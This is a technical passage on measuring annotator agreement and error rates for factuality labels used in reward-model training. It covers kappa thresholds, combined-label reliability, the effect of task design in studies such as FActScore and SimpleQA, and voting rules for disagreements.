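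The 0.60 limit remains in use. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, call it an industry standard for human annotators and apply it to language models that judged a medical chatbot's answers. Two of the judges agreed 97.58% of the time on whether the chatbot had recommended lab tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly all the labels were "no".

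### From kappa to accuracy

Statistics notes from the University of York, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, warn that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation. With a few assumptions, though, it converts directly into an error rate. Suppose that half the claims are false, that two annotators are each right with probability $p$ on true and false claims alike, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

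$$P_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Each annotator calls half the claims true, so chance agreement is 0.5 and

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 4p^2 - 4p + 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

For annotators who do better than guessing, this means $p = (1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$. The usual cut-offs then correspond to these error rates:

| Kappa | Observed agreement | Accuracy of each annotator | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
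| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 53 |
| 0.667 | 0.83 | 0.908 | 92 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.887 | 113 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.816 | 184 |

On a balanced set of claims, annotators can meet McHugh's minimum with about 11% of their labels wrong. Even with a kappa of 0.40, they can be right four times out of five.

If the annotators differ in accuracy, kappa becomes $(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$. A kappa of 0.80 can come from two people who are each right on 94.7% of claims, or from one who never errs and another who is right on 90%. The same cut-off is therefore more lenient when a developer compares an annotator with an infallible expert than when the developer compares two equally accurate annotators with each other.

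The equation also has a second solution, an accuracy of 5.3%. Two annotators who misread the instructions and swapped the labels "true" and "false" could have this accuracy and still have a kappa of 0.80. Agreement alone can't distinguish them from careful annotators. Shared errors, which are more common than swapped labels, also raise kappa and make the calculated accuracy too high.

### The same cut-off when few claims are false

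A more general formula drops the assumptions that half the claims are false and that annotators are equally good on both classes. Let $q$ be the share of claims that are false, $s$ the share of false claims that an annotator marks "false", and $t$ the share of true claims that an annotator marks "true". Each annotator then marks a share $m = qs + (1-q)(1-t)$ of all claims "false", and

$$\kappa = \frac{q(1-q)(s+t-1)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

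When 10% of claims are false, annotators who are right 94.7% of the time reach a kappa of 0.59, and a third of their "false" labels are wrong. This kappa is just below even McHugh's 0.60 threshold, although the same annotators would meet the 0.80 standard if half the claims were false.

Raising the accuracy until kappa is back at 0.80 shows what a fixed cut-off demands, and what it allows, at different base rates:

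| Claims that are false | Accuracy needed for a kappa of 0.80 | All labels that are wrong | "False" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.947 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.979 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 2% | 0.995 | 0.5% | 19% |

Annotators in the last row make a tenth as many mistakes as those in the first, but their "false" labels are more than three times as likely to be wrong. A developer who enforces an agreement threshold of 0.80 on every dataset would reject very careful annotators on skewed datasets, and the "false" labels they accepted there would still be wrong more often than those they accepted on balanced ones.

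Kappa also doesn't show which errors the annotators make. With 10% of claims false, two annotators who never label a true claim false but miss 38% of the false ones also have a kappa of 0.59. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to accept many false statements, whereas one trained on the labels of the annotators who are right 94.7% of the time would learn to penalise some true ones. A single kappa cut-off would rate the two datasets as equally good, so it isn't enough to judge factuality labels.

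Reidsma and Carletta reject a universal threshold because, in their simulations, the pattern of disagreement mattered as well as the amount. Models trained on human labels could be largely unaffected by random mistakes, but they learned a coder's habit of overusing one label.

### One annotator or a combined label?

Kappa and alpha, as researchers usually calculate them, measure the reliability of a single annotator's labels. That is the right measure if one person labels each claim and a second relabels a sample. If three people label every claim and the majority decides, the final labels should be more reliable than any one person's. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, propose measuring the reliability of the combined label, where $k$ is the number of people whose labels are combined. The direct method is to collect two sets of $k$ labels for each item, from different people,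 combine each set into one label, and calculate kappa or alpha between the two resulting sets of combined labels.

Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs that people scored from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. Researchers use only the average of 13 scores per pair. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 scores for each pair. Alpha was 0.574 between single scores and 0.940 between averages of 13. Applied to single scores, McHugh's limit would have rejected the data, even though the averages that researchers use were highly reproducible.

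For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement from the reliability $r$ of a single rating:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.574$ and $k = 13$, the formula gives 0.946, close to the measured 0.940. Two ratings per item are enough to estimate $r$. The formula suits correctness ratings on a numerical scale if the developer trains on their average.

Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes on true-or-false labels, but one can be calculated from the assumptions behind the accuracy calculation. If three annotators are each right 94.7% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 99.2%. With 10% of claims false, kappa would be 0.92 between two such majorities, compared with 0.59 between individuals, and the share of "false" labels that are wrong would fall from 33% to 7%. The Spearman–Brown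 formula gives a kappa of only 0.81 for the majorities.

Real votes will usually help less than this, because they remove independent errors but leave the ones that most annotators share. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-rater reliability, to show how well the labelling process works, and combined reliability, to describe the resulting data. They leave open whether the old cut-offs should apply to combined labels. There is good reason to doubt that they should, because by the Spearman–Brown formula, ratings with a reliability of 0.20 reach 0.80 once a project averages 16 of them. A project could therefore meet the cut-off by paying for more ratings, without improving its guidelines.

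### Comparing groups of annotators

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose replacing fixed cut-offs with a benchmark obtained by having a second group label the same items. Their data are four million judgements of facial expressions, from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who labelled the same videos using the same template. Kappa for the label "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, a difference that must therefore come from the annotators.

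To compare groups directly, they calculate a cross-kappa, $\kappa_x$, which pairs each label from one group with the labels that the other group gave to the same item. They then divide it by the level that agreement within the groups would allow:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

Here $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the kappas within the two groups. Three of their results show how much this can add:

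| Label and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, annotators in each city agreed with one another but not with those in the other city. Kuala Lumpur's labels would pass a 0.60 cut-off. For awe, agreement across the two cities was poor mainly because it was poor within each city.

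The normalised value can also be used to test whether errors are independent. With balanced claims and independent errors, cross-kappa is $(2p_X-1)(2p_Y-1)$ and the kappas within the groups are $(2p_X-1)^2$ and $(2p_Y-1)^2$, so the normalised value is exactly 1 however accurate either group is. A value far below 1 therefore suggests that the annotators in at least one group share mistakes or a standard not found in the other group.

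Most datasets have only one set of labels. For these, Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item. If the original annotators agree much more than the trusted ones, they may have copied from each other or followed guidelines that oversimplify the task. Similar agreement within both groups is reassuring only if the groups also agree with each other. Suppose crowd workers judge medical claims by how plausible they sound and have a kappa of 0.80, while doctors who look up the evidence have a kappa of 0.75. Both groups pass the 0.667 cut-off. If kappa between them is only 0.40, the normalised value is 0.52, and the crowd workers' consistency is little evidence that their labels are medically correct.

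This comparison still doesn't give an error rate. Two groups of poor annotators with independent errors would have a normalised value of 1, and so could two groups that relied on the same mistaken reference work. Wong and colleagues designed the method for judgements such as reading emotions in faces, where they think it unrealistic to assume a correct answer. Where factual claims have correct answers, a developer can ask directly how many labels are wrong.

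### Setting the limit on errors

An agreement threshold for factuality labels should start from the errors the developer can tolerate in each class, which depend on how the reward model will use the labels. Suppose each annotator may miss at most 10% of false claims, and at most 10% of the claims they label false may be true. Two annotators who just meet both limits and make independent errors will have a kappa of 0.64 if half the claims are false, 0.79 if 10% are, and 0.81 if 2% are.

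A kappa below these values means that the annotators exceed at least one of the limits. Shared errors can't explain a low kappa, because they raise it. Labels with a higher kappa may still not be good enough. With 10% of claims false, for example, annotators who never flag a true claim but miss 15% of the false ones have a kappa of 0.84, above the 0.79 that the limits imply.

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, used simulation to derive a limit of this sort for people who timed hand movements in a video. They added systematic and random errors to 300 reference times to create 4,900 simulated evaluators, and worked out the largest error compatible with each value of alpha. All of the trained human evaluators had an alpha above 0.90, which exceeds the usual threshold of 0.80, but one failed the new limit because of relatively large errors. A simulation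 for labels with two categories would vary the probability of a wrong label instead of the size of a timing error.

To confirm that the errors are within the limits, someone has to compare the labels with more accurate ones. Experts can do this efficiently by checking separate random samples of claims labelled "false" and claims labelled "true". In a dataset of 10,000 claims, 10% of them false, an annotator who is right 94.7% of the time would produce about 1,422 "false" labels. If experts checked 200 of these, they would find about 67 wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 40%. That is enough to show that the annotator exceeds a 10% limit on the share of "false" labels that are wrong. A random sample of 200 claims from the whole dataset would contain only about 28 "false" labels.

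Missed false claims are much harder to count. About one "true" label in 160 would be wrong, so the experts might find one error among 200. That result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from almost zero to 2.75%. Across the 8,578 "true" labels, the annotator could have missed hardly any false claims or about 240, a fifth of all the false claims. Even 300 checks with no errors would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling heavily from claims that are likely to be mislabelled, such as those with little supporting evidence, and weighting the results back to the full dataset.

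Another way to use expert labels is to test annotators before they start. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test. All of them passed, with a median score of 97%. Pairs of annotators then coded the papers in the survey and agreed on the main category for 106 of 118, with a kappa of 0.87. If each annotator were right 97% of the time and erred independently, we would expect the pairs to agree on at least 111. The gap is small, but it suggests that the real papers were harder to classify than the test items. Checking whether an accuracy measured elsewhere still holds is a sensible use of agreement.

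But an overall pass mark is a poor test of accuracy on a rare class. If a factuality test contained 90 true claims and 10 false ones, an annotator who missed half of the false claims and got everything else right would still pass, with a score of 95%. Separate pass marks for true and false claims would prevent this, and the test should contain a much higher proportion of false claims than the dataset does.

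The main objection to error-based thresholds is that expert samples are expensive and experts make mistakes too. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff considers accuracy against a trusted standard stronger evidence than agreement, but recommends agreement in practice because such standards are rarely available. A developer who had a trusted standard for the whole dataset would not need annotators. However, Krippendorff makes an exception for testing small subsamples, and an error estimate requires only a small subsample.

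Measuring agreement on a rare label is also expensive, because it takes a large sample. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-coding software, recommends a sample large enough to produce five agreements on each label by chance. If two annotators each marked 10% of claims "false" at random, they would agree on "false" for 1% of claims, so the sample would need 500 claims. If they each marked 2%, it would need 12,500. Experts cost more per claim, especially if the dataset ranges from medicine to tax law, but drawing extra claims from those already labelled "false" avoids much of the expense.

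Experts' mistakes are a more serious problem, because even a low error rate can distort the estimate for a rare class. Suppose that annotators label all 10,000 claims correctly, 1,000 of them "false", and that experts are wrong on 2% of claims of either type. If the experts checked every claim, they would confirm 980 of the "false" labels and wrongly reject 180 of the "true" ones. The annotators would then appear to have missed 180 of 1,160 false claims, or 16%.

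Agreement between experts can help correct for the experts' own errors. On balanced claims, if kappa is 0.80 between annotators and experts and 0.90 between two experts, dividing 0.80 by the square root of 0.90 gives 0.84, which means the annotators are right on 92% of claims. Treating the experts as infallible would give 90%.

A second expert can also recheck every claim on which the first expert and the annotators differ. In a sample of 200 correct "true" labels, the first expert would wrongly reject about four, so this adds little work. Rechecking only the disputed claims can't uncover a mistake that the first expert shares with the annotators, so the developer should treat the resulting error rate as a minimum.

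## How the design of the labelling task changes agreement

How often two annotators agree depends partly on how much text each label covers, what evidence they may consult, and which labels they can choose from. Across recent studies of factuality labels, observed agreement ranges from 52% to 96%. The lowest figures come from researchers and doctors who spent several minutes on each claim, so carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

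### How much text gets one label

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) helped make the atomic claim the usual unit for checking long answers. They asked three commercial systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people, and scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's held 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

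InstructGPT drafted a list of claims, and human annotators corrected it, splitting 18% of the claims further and merging 34%. A second group, made up of freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test, then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers labelled the same biographies. They agreed on 96% of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT, 90% of those by ChatGPT and 88% of those by PerplexityAI.

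The share of unsupported claims fell in the same order, from 43% to 32% to 12%. If the doubly labelled biographies had the same mix of labels as the rest, and the agreement rates cover all three labels, Scott's pi would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Correcting for chance would therefore make the decline in agreement steeper. Min and colleagues found PerplexityAI's errors subtler than the other models', because it drew on search results and sometimes copied a journalist's opinion as fact.

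Only 21% of the disagreements were plain mistakes by an annotator, while about 70% concerned claims whose support was debatable. For example, one biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but the metal detector associated with him had been invented decades earlier by someone else. Another biography called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, and he did produce one music video. In the remaining cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself or the annotators confused two people with similar names.

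With overall agreement of 91%, plain mistakes would account for disagreement on about two claims in a hundred, and debatable claims for about six. Formulas that convert agreement into an error rate count all these disagreements as errors. This is valid only if each debatable claim has a correct label that one of the annotators missed, which has to be established separately.

The two fact-checkers received the same list of claims, so their agreement rate doesn't measure disagreement about the list itself. Different lists can produce very different scores, even when annotators agree completely on the facts. For example, one sentence in the data names three television shows in which Ylona Garcia appeared, and Wikipedia supports only the first. The annotators' list has eight claims, partly because it separates "she appeared in this show" from "this show is a TV show". Four are Supported, two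 are Not-supported, and two are Irrelevant because they only elaborate on unsupported claims, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. It would score 33% with one claim per show and 0% as a single claim.

Rewards that count claims also depend on how finely the software splits an answer. The precision term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is F/(T+1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets 0.82. If the software splits every claim in two, the same answer has 18 supported claims out of 20, so it gets 0.86 and a larger bonus for detail.

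Better guidelines may not make annotators agree on how to split a text into claims. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed instructions for splitting text, with rules for pronouns, conditions and conjunctions, and used them to annotate 13 German administrative documents. Two people independently annotated three of the documents. To compare their lists of claims, software paired the claims with the most similar meanings, discarded weak pairs, and calculated how much the lists overlapped. Agreement remained highly variable even after the researchers had revised the guidelines several times. It was also highly variable between people and language models, and between different language models.

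Three documents are too few for a reliable figure, and the result also depends on how similar two claims must be to count as a pair. But the causes that Schmidt and colleagues describe would affect almost any text. People disagree on how many facts "The dog was brown and very tall" contains, and on whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applies to. Short claims depend on context that the list leaves out, so claims that make sense on their own tend to be long.

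Leaving a condition out of a claim can reverse its label. Suppose an official notice says that applicants under 18 need a parent's signature. One annotator writes "Applicants need a parent's signature", which is false for adults. Another includes the age limit, which makes the claim true. A fact-checker would give the two claims opposite labels, although both annotators understood the notice the same way.

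Checking a finished list of claims is easier than writing one, but judging whether the list is complete is still hard. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a language model split medical conclusions into claims, and two doctors rated the results. On a trial set of 20 sentences, the doctors agreed 96% of the time on whether a claim kept the sentence's meaning, but only 70% of the time on whether the claims together covered the whole sentence. In a larger sample, they rated 96% of the claims faithful. One of the unfaithful claims presented a benefit of melatonin noted in "some studies" as a broader association.

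To get comparable labels, a project should settle on one list of claims before labelling starts, as Min and colleagues did. It should also have two people independently split a sample of answers into claims. If their lists are very different, a difference of a few points between two factuality scores may come from how the answers were split.

### A fixed document or an open search

Once the claims are settled, annotators need something to check them against. Jung and colleagues used Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies to answer one clinical question. They were building a test of how well AI systems draw conclusions like those in the reviews, and needed reliable human labels to validate the test's automatic scoring.

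Two doctors did two tasks. For correctness, they compared each claim from a machine-written conclusion with the full text of the review, and marked it Supported, Contradicted or Not Supported. For coverage, they took each claim from the reviewers' own conclusion and decided whether the machine's paragraph supported it, using only two labels. Each claim took them about six minutes. After the first round they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines, then labelled new claims:

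| Task and round | Claims | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, first round | 50 | 64.0% | 0.423 |
| Correctness, second round | 79 | 72.2% | 0.569 |
| Correctness, both rounds | 129 | 69.1% | 0.519 |
| Coverage, first round | 46 | 78.3% | 0.547 |
| Coverage, second round | 73 | 86.3% | 0.684 |
| Coverage, both rounds | 119 | 83.2% | 0.658 |

Agreement rose by about eight percentage points in both tasks. Jung and colleagues attribute this to better calibration between the doctors, which is plausible, but the samples are too small to confirm it. The standard error of each difference is seven or eight points, even before allowing for correlation between claims from the same conclusion. The second batch might also have been easier.

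The gap between the tasks is less likely to be due to chance, since it appears in both rounds. Labellers read a paragraph and chose between two labels for coverage, but read a long review and chose between three for correctness. Either difference could lower agreement, and the design doesn't separate their effects. Merging Contradicted with Not Supported and recalculating kappa for correctness could show which matters more. If kappa rose to the level for coverage, the extra label would be the main cause.

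The coverage labels are nearly balanced (48 Supported and 71 Not Supported), so we can estimate accuracy fairly well from kappa. If the doctors erred independently, each was right on about 91% of the claims. A third doctor settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more accurate than that.

In both tasks, the two doctors read the same text. They still disagreed on 31% of the correctness labels, so a fixed document doesn't guarantee agreement when it is long and technical. It only rules out disagreements caused by annotators finding different sources.

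Those disagreements can arise even within a single website. In one of the annotation mistakes that Min and colleagues found, the evidence for the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed was in a table on Wikipedia's page about the England team. Unsupported claims can take even more searching. To reject the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, an annotator had to read her page and the film's page and find that neither mentioned the other. A "not supported" label often means that someone searched and found nothing, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

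Restricting the evidence also has a drawback, because a source can be incomplete. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir listed in Google Books. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. All 30 labels could be right as judgements of faithfulness to Wikipedia, but a reward model trained on them as labels for correctness would learn to penalise some true statements.

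An ideal comparison would have the same annotators label the same claims twice, once from a fixed document and once with open search, but none of these studies did this. An easier option is to record the source behind every label. When annotators cite the same passage but disagree, they differ on how to read it and need clearer guidelines. When they cite different passages, the disagreement may come from the search, in which case they need more search time or a shared set of documents.

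### The labels and the wording of the question

The label set can also force annotators to choose between labels when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases in 14 public datasets for testing fact-checking software. Each of the 1,749 items pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Some datasets had a third label for contradictions, which the researchers merged with "not supported".

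Checking every item by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers first had four language models judge each item and explain their reasoning. Where at least one model disagreed with the original label, a language model ran three further checks on whether the disagreeing model's reasoning was complete, logical and well founded. This left 344 items. Two of the researchers separately assessed whether the model's reasoning on each item was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. They spent about four minutes on each item.

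At first the two researchers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 items. These were the hardest fifth of the data, because the software had picked out items where a plausible argument contradicted the original label. In 106 cases, the researchers gave opposite answers about the reasoning although both had said that nothing was debatable. Some of these answers changed when they reviewed the cases for slips, but people often don't notice that a statement has a second reading. A second independent label can therefore reveal ambiguity that an "ambiguous" button would miss.

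After the review, Seo and colleagues concluded that 117 items (6.7% of the full set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. They corrected the wrong labels to create a cleaned test set called ClearFacts, and put the ambiguous items in another set, GrayFacts.

The first two figures are probably too low, since nobody inspected the items on which all four models agreed with a wrong label. But the researchers read a model's argument before deciding, and a persuasive argument could have led them to overturn a correct label, which would raise the figures.

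The problems were concentrated in the "not supported" class, which shrank from about 870 items before the review to 693 afterwards, a net fall of about a fifth. The number of "supported" items rose slightly. The researchers had balanced the two classes in advance, so the rarity of false claims can't explain the difference.

The cleaning also affected the ranking of fact-checking models. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine.

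Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Type of ambiguity | Share | What the document contains | What the statement adds or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | A profile of a fashion photographer called Richardson | It names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says that an offensive tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant" | It says that the company apologised |
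| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's consonants includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | It says that the language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | It says that he weighs around 198 pounds |

The remaining 2.5% had other causes, and some items fit more than one type.

Better instructions could resolve some of this ambiguity. A guideline could state whether annotators may use outside knowledge and whether rounded numbers count as supported. Those two rules would cover about 30% of the ambiguous items. (The numerical example seems clear enough without a rule, because the statement says "around".) Contextual cases need a rule about how much a reader may infer, which is harder to write without creating new borderline cases. Guidelines are least useful for linguistic ambiguity. For example, whether "no offense was meant" counts as an apology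 depends on what a person thinks an apology is.

The original annotators seem to have been stricter than the models. OpenAI's o1 model labelled about 85% of the ambiguous items "supported" and nearly always disagreed with the original labels, so most of those labels must have been "not supported". Some disagreement was inevitable, because the set included only items where a model disagreed with the original label. But items where the models were stricter than the annotators would also have qualified, and there were few of them.

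Annotators probably disagree because "Does the document support this statement?" can mean two things. One annotator asks whether the document says it explicitly, and another asks whether a sensible reader would conclude it from the document. Asking the two questions separately would replace some of this disagreement with a record of whether the statement is explicit in the document or only implied. A developer could then choose which answer to reward.

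### Questions written to have one answer

Another approach is to avoid ambiguous claims. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions that each have one answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for writing them. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not acceptable because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so the question had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Writers couldn't meet this rule by adding "as of 2023".

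One annotator wrote each question and answer, with a link to a source. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether it had a single, lasting answer. OpenAI kept a question only if it passed this judgement, the two answers matched, and the sources came from at least two different websites.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues examined the 56 mismatches by hand. In 15 cases, the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer. The third annotator had given an incomplete answer in seven cases and contradicted their own source in six. The other 28 came from problems with the questions, so the researchers estimated the error rate at about 3%. With 28 cases in 1,000, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to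 4%.

The problems remained despite strict rules and two rounds of checking. For example, one question didn't specify driving or flying distance, and two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Another question asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which had taken place in both 2014 and 2015.

Agreement of 94.4% is stronger evidence of reliability here than it would be for true-or-false labels. Most answers are names, dates or numbers, and two careless annotators would almost never give the same one by chance, so correcting for chance agreement would barely change the figure.

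The annotators also searched the web freely, yet they agreed far more often than the doctors who all worked from the same document. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of open search, but the comparison suggests that a precise question can matter more for agreement than a fixed source.

The 3% estimate leaves out any mistake that all three annotators shared. They could share a mistake by relying on the same source, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website helps, but many websites repeat Wikipedia's claims.

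### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

A year later, researchers at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, list how many remained after each step:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Closely resembled another question | 431 | 2,664 |
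| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Topic or type of answer was too common | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources (answers other than numbers) | 101 | 1,117 |
| Conflicting sources (numbers) | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for current models | 73 | 1,000 |

Most removals from SimpleQA were unrelated to wrong labels. For instance, the dataset had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, all of which could have had correct answers. Only 145 questions were removed because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted.

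Those 145 are nevertheless 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached that stage, about four times the original error estimate. The two figures measure different things, because Haas and colleagues counted conflicts between sources found by search-assisted language models, and such a conflict doesn't prove that the recorded answer is wrong. They had also favoured difficult questions in the earlier steps. When several questions were similar, they tried to keep one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Good models will also be marked wrong when the recorded answer is wrong, so this method collects labelling errors along with hard questions. Developers who choose difficult examples for training face the same problem and should recheck the labels after selecting them.

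Haas and colleagues also corrected answers without removing the questions. Some recorded dates were more precise than the question required, and others were less precise. Some links were dead or irrelevant.

Acceptable ranges replaced exact answers for numerical questions. The original grading instructions required a match to the last significant figure, which is unreasonable for a question like the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal degrees. The new answer is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is accepted. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. The old labels imposed a stricter standard than the questions implied, though they were not exactly wrong.

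### What a narrower task leaves out

Narrowing the task makes errors easier to find and explain. Wei and colleagues could read all 56 mismatches and assign a cause to each. Doing the same for disagreements about long medical answers would require several experts, who might not agree on the causes.

However, labels for short-answer questions cover less of what language models write. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes this as the test's main limitation, because nobody knew whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. A reward model trained on such questions would have a similar limitation, because it would have to score paragraphs full of inferences, summaries and qualified statements.

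Before looking for labelling errors, Seo and colleagues asked a language model to read each statement without its document and discard any that were vague, subjective or dependent on context. This removed about 42% of the statements, which gives a rough indication of how much a strict filter can exclude. In trial samples of 100 statements per dataset, 94 passed from Reveal, but only 32 from LFQA, which consists of long answers to questions, and 15 from RAGTruth.

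One statement that failed the filter was "Employees have 52 days to accept." A reader who has the surrounding text can probably check it, and the filter was deliberately strict, so these figures overstate how many statements are uncheckable. But language models often produce sentences like this, and a reward model has to score them. The 9.1% of items that the researchers later found ambiguous had already passed this filter.

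Filtering claims raises measured agreement, as dropping the "not decidable" labels does, so developers who filter should report the share of claims they removed.

The choice of subject has a similar effect. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, mostly objective claims, and warned that debatable claims could be more common in other fields. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used the same labelled biographies to test newer, openly available models as fact-checkers. A fact-checker that does well on these biographies can check names, dates and careers, but its verdicts on medical or legal advice need a separate test.

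Developers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving the same annotators a set of narrow questions with well-checked answers and an unfiltered random sample of claims from the answers the language model writes during training. If the annotators do poorly on the narrow questions, they need more training or more time. If they agree on 95% of those questions but only 75% of the sampled claims, the developer will probably gain more from rewriting the claims, supplying better evidence or changing the labels than from replacing the annotators.

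## Resolving disagreements between annotators

When annotators disagree about a claim, a developer can take a vote, pay for more labels, weight annotators by their estimated accuracy, ask them to discuss the claim, or have an expert decide. Large projects settle most disagreements with votes and fixed rules because discussion and expert review cost too much to use on every claim. Votes and fixed rules label many false claims as true, though they rarely mislabel true claims.

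### Votes and fixed rules

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 claims are false. Three annotators, working independently, each catch 70% of the false claims and wrongly flag 3% of the true ones. The table sorts the claims by how many annotators flagged them as false:

| Annotators who flagged the claim | False claims | True claims | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 8,214 | 0.003 |
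| One | 189 | 762 | 0.20 |
| Two | 441 | 24 | 0.95 |
| Three | 343 | 0 | Over 0.999 |

A majority vote labels a claim false if at least two annotators flagged it. It misses 216 of the 1,000 false claims, compared with 300 for a single annotator. It reduces wrong flags on true claims much more, from 270 to 24. If a single flag were enough to label a claim false, the project would miss only 27 false claims but wrongly flag 786 true ones.

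These figures assume that annotators pay attention and make independent errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether 400 short texts were consistent with a source passage. Three workers judged each text, at a total cost of about $1.43 per text. Their agreement was so close to chance (a kappa of 0.074) that no voting rule could make the labels reliable. Even when all three workers called a text consistent, the dataset's original label and the researchers' corrected label were both "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time.

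A project can get the result of a three-person vote with fewer labels by starting with two annotators per claim and asking a third only when they disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. In the example, the first two annotators disagree on about 944 claims, so the project pays for 20,944 labels instead of 30,000. A project can also get the result of a five-person vote by starting with three annotators and adding two more whenever the vote is split. This takes an average of 3.3 labels per claim, but it still misses 163 false claims.

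With more than two possible labels, a vote may have no winner, or the winner may be the wrong choice. If two annotators find nothing about a claim and a third finds a government page that refutes it, outvoting the third would be a mistake, because the others lack that information. This supports the rule in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that a Supported or Refuted label overrides NotEnoughInfo. When Supported and Refuted conflict, the majority decides. Labels saying that a claim is unclear or can't be evaluated count only if all three annotators chose them.

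These written rules settled 98% of the factuality labels. Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim for three annotations of about three minutes each, excluding the discussion of the remaining labels. The 98% includes any labels that the rules settled incorrectly. For example, one annotator who mistakes an irrelevant page for proof can override two correct marks. If each annotator makes this mistake on 5% of undecidable claims, at least one of the three will make it on 14% of them.

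### HelpSteer2 and selection for agreement

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is the best-documented public example of adding annotators when the first ones disagree. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, had one annotator per answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 people in the United States through the data company Scale AI. If the first three helpfulness ratings of an answer differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Answers had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth must have needed the extra two.

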